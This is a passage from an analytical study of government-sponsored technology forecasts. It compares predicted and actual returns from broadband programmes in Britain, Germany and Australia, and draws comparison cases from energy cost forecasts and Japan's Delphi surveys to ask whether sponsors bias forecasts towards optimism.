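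## Broadband: coverage targets and predicted economic returns

Fast internet connections were already on sale when Germany, Britain and Australia began to plan national broadband networks around 2009, so forecasters did not have to guess whether the technology would ever work, as they did with fusion power. They had to predict how many homes the networks would reach by a given date, how many customers would sign up, and how much each country would gain.

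### Coverage targets in Germany and Britain

In its broadband strategy of February 2009, the German government promised connections of at least 50 megabits per second (Mbps) to 75 per cent of households by 2014. According to its broadband atlas, coverage was about two thirds at the end of 2014, and the country passed 75 per cent roughly two years late. By then a new coalition had promised 50 Mbps to every household by 2018. Coverage at the end of 2018 was just under 90 per cent.

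According to Building Digital UK's *Superfast Broadband Programme Evaluation* (2025), the British government aimed to bring superfast broadband to 90 per cent of premises by December 2016 and 95 per cent by December 2017. Coverage was 58 per cent in late 2011, and ministers announced in January 2018 that it had reached 95 per cent.

These misses are small compared with those for self-driving cars. A coverage target is partly a promise to fund construction, and a government that falls behind can pay network companies to build more. But a coverage figure doesn't show how many of the covered homes the companies would have connected without public money, and any forecast of the return on that money depends heavily on this number.

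### Britain's 20 pounds for every pound

In November 2013 the British culture ministry published a forecast that its broadband spending would return about £20 for every £1. The ministry was running the programme and had commissioned the forecast a year earlier. The consultancy SQW led the work, with Cambridge Econometrics and the economist Pantelis Koutroumpis.

SQW's *UK Broadband Impact Study* (2013) starts from the speed of firms' connections. The consultants divided the country into ten bands by population density and projected the speeds available in each band up to 2024, with and without public money. They assumed that the smallest firms might take up to ten years to adopt a faster service, and that any firm would need three more years to benefit fully. They also assumed that a firm whose speed doubled within a year would become 0.3 per cent more productive. SQW took support for this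 figure from researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, who had found that a doubling of speed was associated with 0.3 percentage points more economic growth in richer countries.

Most of the predicted gain came from this productivity effect. The rest came from rural jobs that would otherwise have disappeared, commuting time that people working from home would spend on work, and carers and disabled people who could take a job at home. In billions of pounds of gross value added for 2024:

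5.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 6.3

The forecast was careful in some ways. SQW left out the economic benefit of building the network, reasoning that the same money would have paid for other construction. It also left out consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they are charged. It used assumptions it considered conservative and tested them in a simulation with 10,000 trials, 90 per cent of which gave a return between £17 and £27.

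That narrow range should have worried readers more than it reassured them, because the simulation varied the most uncertain inputs within limits that SQW had chosen. The limits for the effect of doubling speed, for example, were 0.19 and 0.44 per cent, so even the most pessimistic trial cut that effect by only about a third. On the day the study came out, Jonathan Liebenau of the London School of Economics called its view optimistic.

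The return also depended on how many years of benefits SQW counted. It was £6 over the first ten years and £20 over the full period to 2024, so about 70 per cent of the forecast benefit fell in the last few years. In those years the forecast depended most on the assumption that companies would not have built the networks without a subsidy. SQW thought there was "very little prospect" of large unsubsidised networks in these areas. One reason was that BT, which won most of the contracts, forecast that its investment would take 15 years to pay off even with the subsidy.

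### What the evaluations measured

The web page for the *UK Broadband Impact Study* (2013) shows that the ministry had planned from the start to follow the forecast with a second study after the roll-out. Few sponsors of the forecasts in earlier chapters did this. The market research firm Ipsos MORI led the evaluation, but Koutroumpis worked on both studies, so the evaluation team was not entirely separate from the forecasting team.

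Ipsos MORI's *Annex E*, which gives the calculations behind the 2018 evaluation, reports a return of £1.96. The evaluators compared firms and found that those in areas with subsidised broadband had raised turnover per worker by 0.38 per cent by 2016. They counted only firms that had stayed at the same address, because otherwise a productive company's move to a better-connected village would look like a national gain. They also estimated that 40 per cent of the premises would have got faster broadband within three years anyway.

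£38,120 of value added per worker × 0.38% ≈ £145

£145 × 9.6 workers ≈ £1,391 per firm

£1,391 × 408,000 firms × 60% ≈ £340 million in 2016

Productivity gains up to 2016 came to £692 million in present value, and lower long-term unemployment added £38 million. The largest benefit was £932 million of consumer welfare, which the evaluators estimated from people's reported well-being at £222 a year for each upgraded property. The cost was £848 million.

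SQW had not counted consumer welfare. On the same measure, the 2018 evaluation implies a return of 86 pence per pound, so the programme had not yet generated as much output as it cost. But Ipsos MORI pointed out that four years of benefits are too few to judge a network that will last for decades.

Two later evaluations used longer periods. DCMS's *Superfast Broadband Programme* (2021), which Ipsos MORI wrote for the ministry, estimated a return of £3.60 to £5.10 by 2030. Ipsos' *Superfast Broadband Programme* (2024) covered only the programme's third phase, which reached more remote places at a much higher cost per home.

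| Study | What counts as a benefit | Years | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQW, 2013 | output | 2009–2024 | £20 |
| SQW, 2013 | output | first ten years | £6 |
| Ipsos MORI, 2018 | output and consumer welfare | 2012–2016 | £1.96 |
| Ipsos MORI, 2018 | output | 2012–2016 | £0.86 |
| DCMS, 2021 | output and house prices | 2012–2030 | £3.60–£5.10 |
| DCMS, 2021 | output | 2012–2030 | £2.50–£2.80 |
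| Ipsos, 2024 (third phase) | output, house prices and lower emissions | 2016–2030 | up to £8.01 |
| Ipsos, 2024 (third phase) | output and house prices | 2016–2030 | £1.87–£4.70 |
| Ipsos, 2024 (third phase) | output and prices of homes sold since the upgrade | 2016–2030 | £0.89–£2.11 |
| Ipsos, 2024 (third phase) | output | 2016–2030 | £0.17–£0.19 |

The evaluators did not publish the output-only figures for 2018 and 2024, but they follow from the tables of benefits and costs.

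### Results or counting?

The fall from £20 to £1.96 exaggerates the forecast's error because the two figures cover different periods. The fairest comparison for the £1.96 is SQW's ten-year figure of £6. According to DCMS, the programme had produced about £1.2 billion of extra output for about £1.35 billion of public money by March 2019.

£1.2 billion ÷ £1.35 billion ≈ £0.89

The return on SQW's own terms was about a seventh of the forecast. SQW's calculations also included a small fund for community networks and vouchers for city firms, but these could not account for such a large difference.

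Part of the gap arose because some homes and firms would have got faster broadband without the subsidy. If every upgrade had depended on the subsidy, the return would have been about £1.60, so this error explains less than a factor of two of the gap, but it grows with time. In the third phase, 81 per cent of upgrades depended on the subsidy after one year, but only 49 per cent after four. If that share kept falling by 16 per cent a year, it would be below a quarter by the eighth year, and SQW expected most of its benefits later than that.

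The rest of the gap, roughly a factor of four, arose because firms gained less than SQW expected. DCMS found that the programme had raised average download speeds by only about 9 Mbps in the areas it reached, because many customers did not buy the fastest service on offer. SQW's forecast depended on firms moving to faster connections year after year.

A defender of the forecast could object that the evaluators counted too strictly, since they ignored firms that had moved and most of the extra sales. To test this objection as generously as possible, we can start with Ipsos's estimate that the whole programme had raised local businesses' turnover by about £2.6 billion a year by 2021. Value added is about 32 per cent of turnover in Britain.

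£2.6 billion × 32% ≈ £0.8 billion a year

Even if none of those sales had been taken from firms elsewhere, the gain would have been far below the £6.3 billion that SQW forecast for 2024. The gap therefore arose mainly because the actual gain was smaller than forecast, rather than because of how displaced sales were counted.

Building Digital UK's figures on speed and output look more favourable. It reports that a 1 per cent rise in speed raised output by 0.019 per cent. At that rate, doubling speed would raise output by about 1.3 per cent, four times what SQW assumed. But it lists this among the local effects, which include business that moved from elsewhere. Academic estimates of this kind can be correct for the firms in the sample but of little use for estimating a country's growth.

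The jobs forecast shows the same difficulty. SQW predicted that public money would lead to about 20,000 extra jobs nationally by 2024. Building Digital UK counts 23,700 jobs created by the end of 2021, but this does not confirm the forecast, because these are local jobs and some of them moved from areas whose losses the evaluators could not measure. Ipsos MORI had judged in 2018 that the local growth was probably largely neutral for the country.

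The results of the later evaluations depend much more on which benefits are counted. Between 2018 and 2021 the evaluators replaced reported well-being with house prices, reasoning that what buyers pay is better evidence than what people report. House prices accounted for more than 90 per cent of measured benefits in the third phase, and without them it returned less than 20 pence of output per pound. A survey of households in that phase found no detectable effect on well-being, although the questions may not have been sensitive enough to pick one up.

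The highest figure, £8.01, includes the value of the carbon emissions that people would avoid by commuting less. Ipsos found that people in the upgraded areas worked from home more often, but its household survey showed no change in their commuting times. Ipsos therefore wrote that the low estimate for this benefit should be zero, and left it out of the main ratio. The data on this phase can support any return from 17 pence to £8, depending on which benefits are counted.

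The programme may still be worth paying for, because faster broadband has value to a village that output does not capture. The ministry also published a return of £1.96 five years after it had published £20, which suggests it was willing to release unflattering numbers. But £1.96 was close to the £2 that officials usually look for, and it reached that level because the evaluators had added a benefit that the forecast left out.

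### Australia's plan to earn 7 per cent

In 2009 the Australian government decided to build a National Broadband Network through a new state-owned company, NBN Co. The company would run optical fibre to 90 per cent of premises and serve the rest by wireless and satellite. The government then paid the consultancies McKinsey and KPMG A$25 million for an implementation study, which was published in May 2010.

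The study examined how to carry out the government's existing decision to build the network. It explicitly did not evaluate that decision, and it did not compare the network's costs with its benefits to society. iTnews' *Government claims NBN will pay itself off* reports the study's main results, an annual return of 6 to 7 per cent on A$26 billion of public money and repayment within 15 years. These results depended on half of Australians taking up the service. iTnews' *Economists, analysts dispute NBN study numbers* reports that critics at the time doubted so many people would sign up, and questioned the assumption that customers would get faster connections for the price they already paid.

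NBN Co's first corporate plan followed in December 2010. It forecast a capital cost of A$35.9 billion, a return of 7.04 per cent and a network reaching 1.7 million premises by June 2013, according to the government's summary in PM Transcripts, an official archive. By that date, the network had reached only about 200,000. In the meantime, the government had raised its planned investment from A$27.5 billion to A$30.4 billion, according to the Australian Government's *Appendix A* to the 2012 budget. The forecast return still rose slightly, to 7.1 per cent, according to iTnews' *NBN Co's second corporate plan in numbers*.

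After a new government took office in September 2013, NBN Co completed a different network, keeping much of the old copper and cable and building fibre to the home in only part of the country. The forecast of 7 per cent therefore applied to a plan that nobody carried out, as with the American fusion dates, but it was still badly wrong as a guide for taxpayers. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *National Broadband Network* (2016) put the company's accumulated losses at A$8.3 billion by June 2016. Three years later, the government's A$29.5 billion of equity had a fair value of A$8.7 billion, according to iTnews' *NBN Co's fair value estimated at just $8.7 billion* and the Budget Office figures quoted by OzSpeedTest's *Department of Finance dismisses idea of discretionary NBN write-down*. The Budget Office warned that fair value can change. In 2022 a new pricing plan wrote off just over A$30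 billion, or about 80 per cent of the losses, according to a commentary in Independent Australia.

Returns fell short of the forecast even though take-up exceeded it. More than eight million homes and businesses now use the network, roughly two thirds of those it can reach. The forecast was half, which critics in 2010 had considered too high. But the implementation study had assumed no deal with Telstra, the former state monopoly that owned the copper lines. The government later made one and paid Telstra to move its customers to the new network, which left many households with no fixed-line alternative.

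### A new sponsor and a new study

The change of government offers a rare test, because a second sponsor with the opposite interest commissioned its own work on the same network. The new ministers had campaigned for a cheaper network. A strategic review that they ordered in 2013 estimated that the old plan would need A$73 billion of funding at its peak, far more than NBN Co had forecast, and that the mixed network they preferred would need about A$41 billion. The mixed network eventually needed about A$51 billion, about a quarter more than the review had estimated, so the new sponsor's forecast was also too optimistic about its own project.

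The ministers also appointed a panel under the economist Michael Vertigan to do the cost-benefit analysis that the 2010 study had left out. The Australian Government's *Independent cost-benefit analysis of broadband and review of regulation* (2014) compares three ways of building the network with building nothing more.

| Option | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|
| Companies build where it pays, without subsidy | A$24.0 billion |
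| Mixed network, the new government's policy | A$17.9 billion |
| Fibre to almost every home, the old government's policy | A$1.8 billion |

To value speed, the panel used a survey that asked households to choose between broadband plans with different speeds and prices. An extra megabit per second was worth A$1.50 a month to people with very slow connections, 70 cents to those with 50 Mbps, and nothing to those with 90 Mbps. Fibre scored badly because it cost more, took longer to build, and mostly offered speeds for which people would not pay extra. The mixed network did better than fibre in 98 per cent of a large set of simulations with varied assumptions.

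Under the new sponsor, the conclusion changed to favour the policy that ministers had already adopted. But the panel also found that this policy left the country A$6.1 billion worse off than an unsubsidised network would. Most of that loss came from wireless and satellite services for remote areas, which cost A$4.8 billion and brought benefits of about A$0.6 billion. The panel put the cost of each additional rural connection at almost A$7,000, which it would hardly have done if it had only wanted to please its sponsor.

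More importantly, the first government asked how to build its network and at what return, while the second asked which network was worth building. Financial return differs from benefit to society, so both sets of consultants could have calculated correctly and still reached opposite conclusions. The panel also started its analysis in 2014, when some fibre was already in the ground, and did not try to judge whether the 2009 decision had been reasonable.

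The panel's own result depended on its choice of method. Using the survey, it estimated the benefits of the unsubsidised network at more than A$40 billion. When it used the plans that NBN Co's first customers had bought, the estimate fell to around A$15 billion, less than the network's expected cost of roughly A$17.6 billion. The panel reported both figures and used the higher one as its main estimate. The choice between fibre and copper depended on the ranking of the options, which stayed much the same under both methods.

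### Forecasts that were too low

The Vertigan panel also paid the consultancy Communications Chambers to forecast how much speed households would need. The consultants listed 13 kinds of internet use and 192 types of household, and calculated how often several people would be online at once. They concluded that the median household would need 15 Mbps in 2023, and that only one in twenty would need 43 Mbps or more. Two people who each watched a high-definition film, browsed the web and made a video call at the same time would need just over 14 Mbps.

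By 2023 most customers of the network were paying for 50 Mbps or more. This suggests that the forecast was much too low, but many people buy more speed than they use, and NBN Co had made its 50 Mbps plans cheap. The forecast had no criterion that could settle whether it was right, because nobody measures what a household needs. Other forecasts were too high. The panel cites a European study that expected an average demand of 165 Mbps by 2020.

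A low demand forecast suited a government that wanted a cheaper network. But Communications Chambers had already built its model for Britain, so it did not invent the method for this client. The panel argued that its advice did not depend on the forecast, since NBN Co could build the mixed network first and replace the copper with fibre once demand had grown. In 2020 the same side of politics that had chosen copper announced such an upgrade for millions of homes.

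In Britain, network companies had to forecast how many customers would sign up when they bid for broadband contracts, and their forecasts were too low. The public subsidy covered the difference between a network's cost and its expected revenue, so a company that forecast fewer customers could ask for more money. Take-up in the first phase reached 60 per cent, which DCMS found was higher than the companies had forecast. Ipsos later concluded that many of the early contracts would have been commercially viable without any subsidy.

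SQW had relied on BT's pessimism about these investments when it argued that little would happen without public money. That pessimism raised the subsidy and also made the forecast of its benefits look better.

The ministry had protected itself against the first of these effects. Its contracts required companies to return part of the money if building cost less than they had forecast or take-up was higher. DCMS expected these repayments to reduce the public cost of the upgrades completed by March 2019 from £1.35 billion to £727 million, which would nearly double the programme's return.

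## Comparison cases: energy costs and Japan's expert surveys

Forecasts of self-driving cars, fusion power and the returns on broadband mostly proved too optimistic, but these fields are known for their disappointments, so almost any forecaster would look optimistic in them. Testing whether government-sponsored forecasts lean towards optimism requires cases where forecasts could also have proved too pessimistic. Energy costs are a good first case because governments have promoted solar and wind power at least as eagerly as self-driving cars, and researchers record equipment costs each year.

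### Energy costs that fell faster than forecast

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a middle estimate of a future cost and a range around it. The team's database holds 25 sets of such answers, collected between 2007 and 2016. The other forecasts came from four statistical models, which the team ran from various past starting years.

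The models assume that costs will keep falling as they have before. Some use Moore's law, under which a cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Others use Wright's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

Both the experts and the models were too pessimistic about costs. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the middle forecast was higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models came closer than the experts for five of the six. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often, partly because the experts tended to give narrower ranges.

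The forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead. The six technologies also belong to one sector, so whatever made one cheaper probably helped the others, and the result is closer to one observation than to six. Anadon, the paper's senior author, similarly called for more research beyond this period and these related technologies.

Meng and colleagues think the forecasts missed how policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Wright's law shows how such a change could mislead a careful forecaster. Suppose a solar panel costs €100 and its cost falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles. The forecaster expects production to double twice, but subsidies attract so many buyers that it doubles five times.

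€100 × 0.8² = €64 (forecast)

€100 × 0.8⁵ ≈ €33 (outcome)

The forecast is almost twice the outcome, although the forecaster had the effect of each doubling exactly right. In practice, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, traditional energy models have consistently made both errors, underestimating the amount of renewable energy and overestimating its price.

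The European Union's research programme paid for most of the comparison by Meng and colleagues, and a programme funded by Britain's business ministry also contributed. Both sponsors promote clean energy, so they would welcome the finding that it gets cheaper faster than expected. But the researchers compared forecasts with recorded costs for the technologies that had both, which left a sponsor little to influence.

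A sponsor can influence expert estimates more easily through the conditions it attaches to the question. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, found that experts estimated lower future costs when they assumed higher research spending, but were no more or less confident. More research probably does lower costs. But a ministry that asks only about a generous budget will get lower cost estimates, stated with the same confidence.

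What experts are asked matters too. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised, instead of estimating its cost. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. If the experts had simply been biased against these technologies, changing the question would probably not have helped so much.

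### Official solar forecasts

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from official bodies. Through the 2000s and much of the 2010s, the International Energy Agency's main scenario showed the world's yearly solar installations roughly levelling off, but they kept climbing. The US Energy Information Administration, the statistical office of the Department of Energy, assumed in its reference case that current laws would not change. The solar tax credit therefore ended on schedule in the forecast, but Congress extended it several times.

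Both bodies can correctly reply that these scenarios described what would follow from existing or announced policies, and that governments then did more. Many energy projections are also conditional. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) explains that they often describe the best path under stated conditions, and that even modellers who aim for realism often fail to predict what happens.

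The sponsors' interests don't explain the error well. The agency's member governments founded it in 1974, after the oil crisis, mainly to protect their oil supplies, and some critics think it has been too close to the oil industry. But many of the same governments were subsidising solar power and would have benefited from a high forecast. Like the two bodies' forecasts, those from the individual experts and trend models in the 2021 comparison were too pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

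So cautious modelling is the better explanation, though it doesn't excuse repeating the same error for so long. A forecaster who had treated the earlier misses as a reference class would have raised the next estimate. An official forecaster may find that awkward, because it would mean predicting that the legislature will change the law. The American forecasts were too low because they took the expiry date in a statute as given. The British contractors of 2017 also relied on the government's official position, but their forecast was too high because that position was an ambition to have the rules for self-driving cars ready in time.

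The forecasts also had different purposes. The British government wanted to show the size of an opportunity, whereas an energy agency's main scenario often serves as a baseline for measuring the effect of new policies. A low baseline makes a new solar subsidy look more effective, so even a ministry that promotes solar power has little reason to object to a low forecast.

### Japan's surveys since 1971

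About every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked researchers when they expect particular advances. NISTEP, a research institute of the education and science ministry, has run the surveys since the fifth round in 1992. A government body organises the surveys itself, so they are not strictly commissioned forecasts, but the interests are similar. The ministry funds research, and NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) shows that nearly half of the respondents to the ninth round worked at universities. The call for participants in the latest round, NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第1回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), says that the results will inform the government's science plans. That round covers about 836 topics up to 2055.

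The surveys use the Delphi method. A panel writes a list of possible developments, called topics, such as an HIV vaccine. Experts estimate when each will happen and how important it is, then see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. The forecast is the median year in the final answers.

NISTEP has checked whether its past forecasts came true, which few sponsors do. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels found about 70 per cent of the topics from the first five rounds at least partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), which NISTEP commissioned, found almost the same share among 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 rounds.

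The forecasts looked up to thirty years ahead, and most of the topics in the 70 per cent were only partly realised. The same institute's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) gives the results for each round about twenty years later, as percentages of all topics.

| Round | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected early in the 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 24 |
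| 1977 | 21 | 63 | 16 | 32 |
| 1982 | 20 | 51 | 29 | 27 |
| 1987 | 16 | 55 | 29 | 13 |
| 1992 | 10 | 58 | 32 | 2 |

The last column suggests that the fall from 28 to 10 per cent had a cause other than worsening expert judgement. By 1992 the surveys contained hardly any topics that experts expected to be realised soon, so the panels judged many forecasts before the predicted dates had passed. Later rounds also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on society as well as on engineers and is harder to judge.

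The category "partly realised" is generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 round that the panels judged in 2009 to have arrived more than five years early, and all thirteen were only partly realised. One was that humanity would help to bring the earth's heat budget into balance, which experts had expected in 2016, but the earth was still warming in 2009. The evaluators in the 2023 study also counted a topic as partly realised if its definition was unclear but it had come about to some extent, so a vague topic had a better chance of being counted than a precise one.

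### From 70 per cent to 25 per cent

In an outside evaluation, *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues (2026) found a much lower average accuracy of no more than 25 per cent. They assessed 167 transport topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 rounds.

The gap between 25 and 70 per cent is less contradictory than it seems, because the scoring rule can change the result a lot. In Japan's figures for 1992, 10 per cent of topics count as successes if they must be fully realised, and 68 per cent if partly realised ones count too. Giving half a mark for each partly realised topic yields 39 per cent. Japan's evaluators also didn't compare predicted and actual years, because they often couldn't establish when a topic had been realised, so a technology that arrived fifteen years late could still count as a success.

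Transport was also one of the weaker fields in Japan's own evaluation, along with energy. In 1971 experts expected a traffic control system for large cities by 1983, but in 1992 they forecast it for 2003. NISTEP suggests that these fields depend on large-scale planning, which governments have to revise often, and Yokoo adds that cost was a frequent obstacle. HSE University, whose researchers wrote the 2026 study, quotes Sukharev as saying that medium-term forecasts go wrong because experts find it hard to tell which of several similar technologies will win commercially. For example, they struggled to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen ones.

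Sponsorship may have contributed to the low scores in transport and energy, but the surveys included no privately sponsored group for comparison. The state plans and builds a great deal in these fields, and experts may have trusted official plans, as the British contractors did. Large projects also run late, however, when no ministry pays for the forecast.

### Too early and too late

Neither 25 nor 70 per cent shows in which direction the experts were wrong. Yokoo's examples include clear errors both ways.

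The forecasts for preventing the spread of cancer were too optimistic. In 1977 experts expected a practical method by 1993. In 1992 they expected one by 2007 or 2011, depending on which of two panels had listed the topic. The expected date had moved back by fourteen to eighteen years in fifteen years, or about one year for each year that passed, as people often say of fusion. In the ninth round, published in 2010, experts expected a drug to be developed in 2023 and to be in general use in 2032.

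The experts were far too cautious about cloning. In the sixth survey, they expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the method, because a median can hide the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Forecasts for life science as a whole were also too cautious. The 1992 experts expected 46 of its topics to be realised after 2010, but the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised earlier than expected.

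Across all five rounds, 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that experts had expected to be realised after the date of the check had already been at least partly realised. This is evidence against a general lean towards optimism, but it is weaker than it looks because the percentages depend heavily on counting partial realisations.

The unrealised topics are also imperfect evidence of optimism, because the panels sometimes listed rival technologies that couldn't all succeed, and experts were asked for a date for each. A forecast can also fail even though the broader goal is met, as happened with solar cells. In 1987 the experts expected large amorphous silicon cells to convert more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity by 1998, and in 1992 they moved the date to 2004. Such cells never came, but crystalline silicon panels passed 20 per cent and became very cheap. Energy forecasters elsewhere,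 meanwhile, were too pessimistic about solar power.

Asking experts the same questions twice may reduce their optimism a little. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that its second questionnaire moved the expected date two to three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the range of answers for about half. But *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia and found that answers usually became more spread out in the second round, and that experts' ratings of importance shifted in a consistent direction. The two results may differ because the first mainly concerns dates. Both show that what the organiser shows respondents between rounds can change the result, so having thousands of respondents doesn't protect a Delphi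 survey from its sponsor's influence.

### Government documents and other sources

The most direct comparison between government forecasts and others is in Fye and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts from government documents had about the same success rate as those from other sources. Across the whole sample, predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

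This is real evidence against the idea that governments are unusually bad forecasters, but it doesn't rule out a consistent lean, because a success rate records how many forecasts were right and ignores the direction of the rest. Suppose that ministries and companies each make 100 forecasts, of which 40 come true on time. Of the companies' 60 misses, 30 are five years too early and 30 are five years too late. All 60 of the ministries' misses are five years too early. The average signed errors are:

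Companies: (30 × −5 + 30 × 5) ÷ 100 = 0 years

Ministries: (60 × −5) ÷ 100 = −3 years

Both groups have a success rate of 40 per cent, but only the ministries' forecasts are biased. An investor who relied on the ministries' dates would consistently spend too early.

The even split between early and late dates doesn't settle the question either, because it combines government forecasts with others. If the government dates tended to be too early and the rest slightly too late, the total could still balance. Researchers also can't average timing errors for events that haven't happened. A forecast of a fusion plant for 1998, for example, is wrong by an unknown number of years. Measuring timing errors only for events that occurred therefore leaves out many of the most optimistic forecasts.

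Fye and colleagues also had to interpret government forecasts more than other forecasts before scoring them. Vague wording gives a scorer more room to be generous, as the Japanese panels were, so the similar success rates may overstate the government forecasts' accuracy. It is equally possible that a strict reading would understate it.

Government documents are also a much broader category than forecasts paid for by a ministry that promotes the technology. They include military studies of foreign weapons, whose sponsors may have reason to exaggerate a threat, or no reason to exaggerate anything. The study also tested whether and when events occurred, but not how much money they brought in, which the German forecast of Level 3 cars got most wrong.

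## Do the cases show a sponsor effect?

Most of the government forecasts that can now be checked were too optimistic, but that alone doesn't show that the sponsors caused the optimism. The table below compares the main cases.

| Topic, sponsor and year | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 cars, German economics ministry, 2015 | How much could Germany gain? | 6.22 million sold worldwide in 2025 | well under 138,000 | far too high | fixed German market share, stated |
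| Driverless cars, same study | When will they reach public roads at normal speeds? | not before 2030 | robotaxis from 2020 | too cautious | exception for limited areas, stated |
| Self-driving vehicles, British government, 2017 | How big is the opportunity for British industry? | 790,000 sold in Britain in 2025 | none or almost none | far too high | stated in the report |
| Self-driving vehicles, British government, 2020 | the same | 44,000 sold in Britain in 2025 | none or almost none | too high | stated in the report, missing from the news release |
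| AI in manufacturing, German economics ministry, 2018 | How much value will AI add? | €31.8 billion by 2023 | nobody can observe it | probably too high | none in the summary |
| Fusion, American energy agency, 1976 | When could a demonstration reactor start? | 1998 | no reactor | no score possible | a budget that never came, stated |
| ITER, seven partners, 2006 | When will it start? | 2016 | now 2034 | too early | funding, which the partners provided |
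| Broadband, British culture ministry, 2013 | What will £1 return? | £20 of output by 2024, including £6 in the first ten years | about £0.89 by 2019 | too high | little building without subsidy, stated |
| Broadband, Australian government, 2010 | How to build the network, and at what return? | 6 to 7 per cent a year | about A$30 billion of losses written off | too high | half of Australians sign up, stated |
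| Solar power, International Energy Agency, 2000s and 2010s | What happens under existing policies? | yearly installations level off | they kept climbing | far too low | no new policies, stated |
| Many technologies, Japanese government, since 1971 | When will each advance arrive? | a year for each topic | about 70 per cent at least partly realised | both ways | none |

Seven of the eleven forecasts were too optimistic or probably too optimistic, and two were too cautious. The forecasts are not all independent, because two come from one German study and two from nearly the same British team. In the fusion, solar and Japanese cases, public bodies made the forecasts themselves instead of commissioning them.

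### What the forecasts have in common

In their vehicle forecasts, Cacilo and colleagues kept the market share of German carmakers and suppliers fixed while the technology changed, and the British contractors did the same for British manufacturers. But market shares are most likely to change when a new technology arrives, and the companies that now run large driverless taxi services are American and Chinese.

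The forecasters also took their growth rates from banks and consultancies, and conditions in the reports tended to be missing from the headlines. One example comes from Cambridge Econometrics, a contractor on the 2017 British forecast, which titled its announcement *Transport ‘revolution’ worth £28bn to the UK by 2035*. The £28 billion is what British buyers would spend on self-driving vehicles, including imported ones. The announcement does give the underlying assumption of 1.1 million vehicles in Britain, which comes from one of several scenarios. In the 2017 report, which Connected Places Catapult later updated, the contractors estimated that making the vehicles would add £6.9 billion of value in Britain and making the automation technology £1.2 billion. They wrote that only the £1.2 billion, about one twenty-third of the figure in the title, should count as additional, because the new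 vehicles would replace ordinary ones.

But the forecasts failed in different ways. Fusion power has not arrived. Level 3 cars went on sale in Germany later than forecast and found few buyers. Broadband worked, but British firms gained far less from it than the consultants expected. Driverless taxis came ten years before the German researchers thought possible, and most of the business went to companies outside Germany. A ministry's wish for a high figure could explain a generous forecast of national market share, but hardly why laser physicists took twelve years longer than they had planned.

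### Other explanations

Private forecasters were at least as enthusiastic. KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), which the carmakers' trade body SMMT commissioned, predicted a "£51 billion prize" for Britain and over 300,000 jobs. Two years later the government's contractors forecast about 37,000 jobs, roughly an eighth as many. The two studies counted different things, since KPMG included the wider economy, but the government's forecast was clearly not the boldest. The government's 2020 edition was also far below the commercial market report it cited. If enthusiasm for self-driving cars produced the errors, government money may have added little to them.

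Private forecasters are a poor control group because few of them have nothing to gain from their forecasts. Consultancies sell advice on new technologies, banks hope to finance the companies that make them, and a carmakers' trade body wants public support for carmakers. Comparing a ministry's contractors with these firms can show that governments are no worse than the industry, but not how optimistic a disinterested forecaster would have been.

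Ordinary planning error also produces optimism without a sponsor. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, retell Daniel Kahneman's story about a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Nobody had paid for a short estimate or would have rewarded one, yet the members privately estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

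Planning error of this kind probably accounts for much of ITER's delay. It explains the vehicle forecasts less well, because the consultants were predicting what carmakers and drivers would do and had no plan of their own. An outsider should find it easier to look at past cases, as the curriculum expert did when asked.

A lack of funding explains even less. It is a good defence of the American fusion dates and a partial one of the Australian forecast, since a new government changed the network's design. But governments funded ITER and British broadband, and a lack of government funding was not what kept drivers from buying Level 3 cars.

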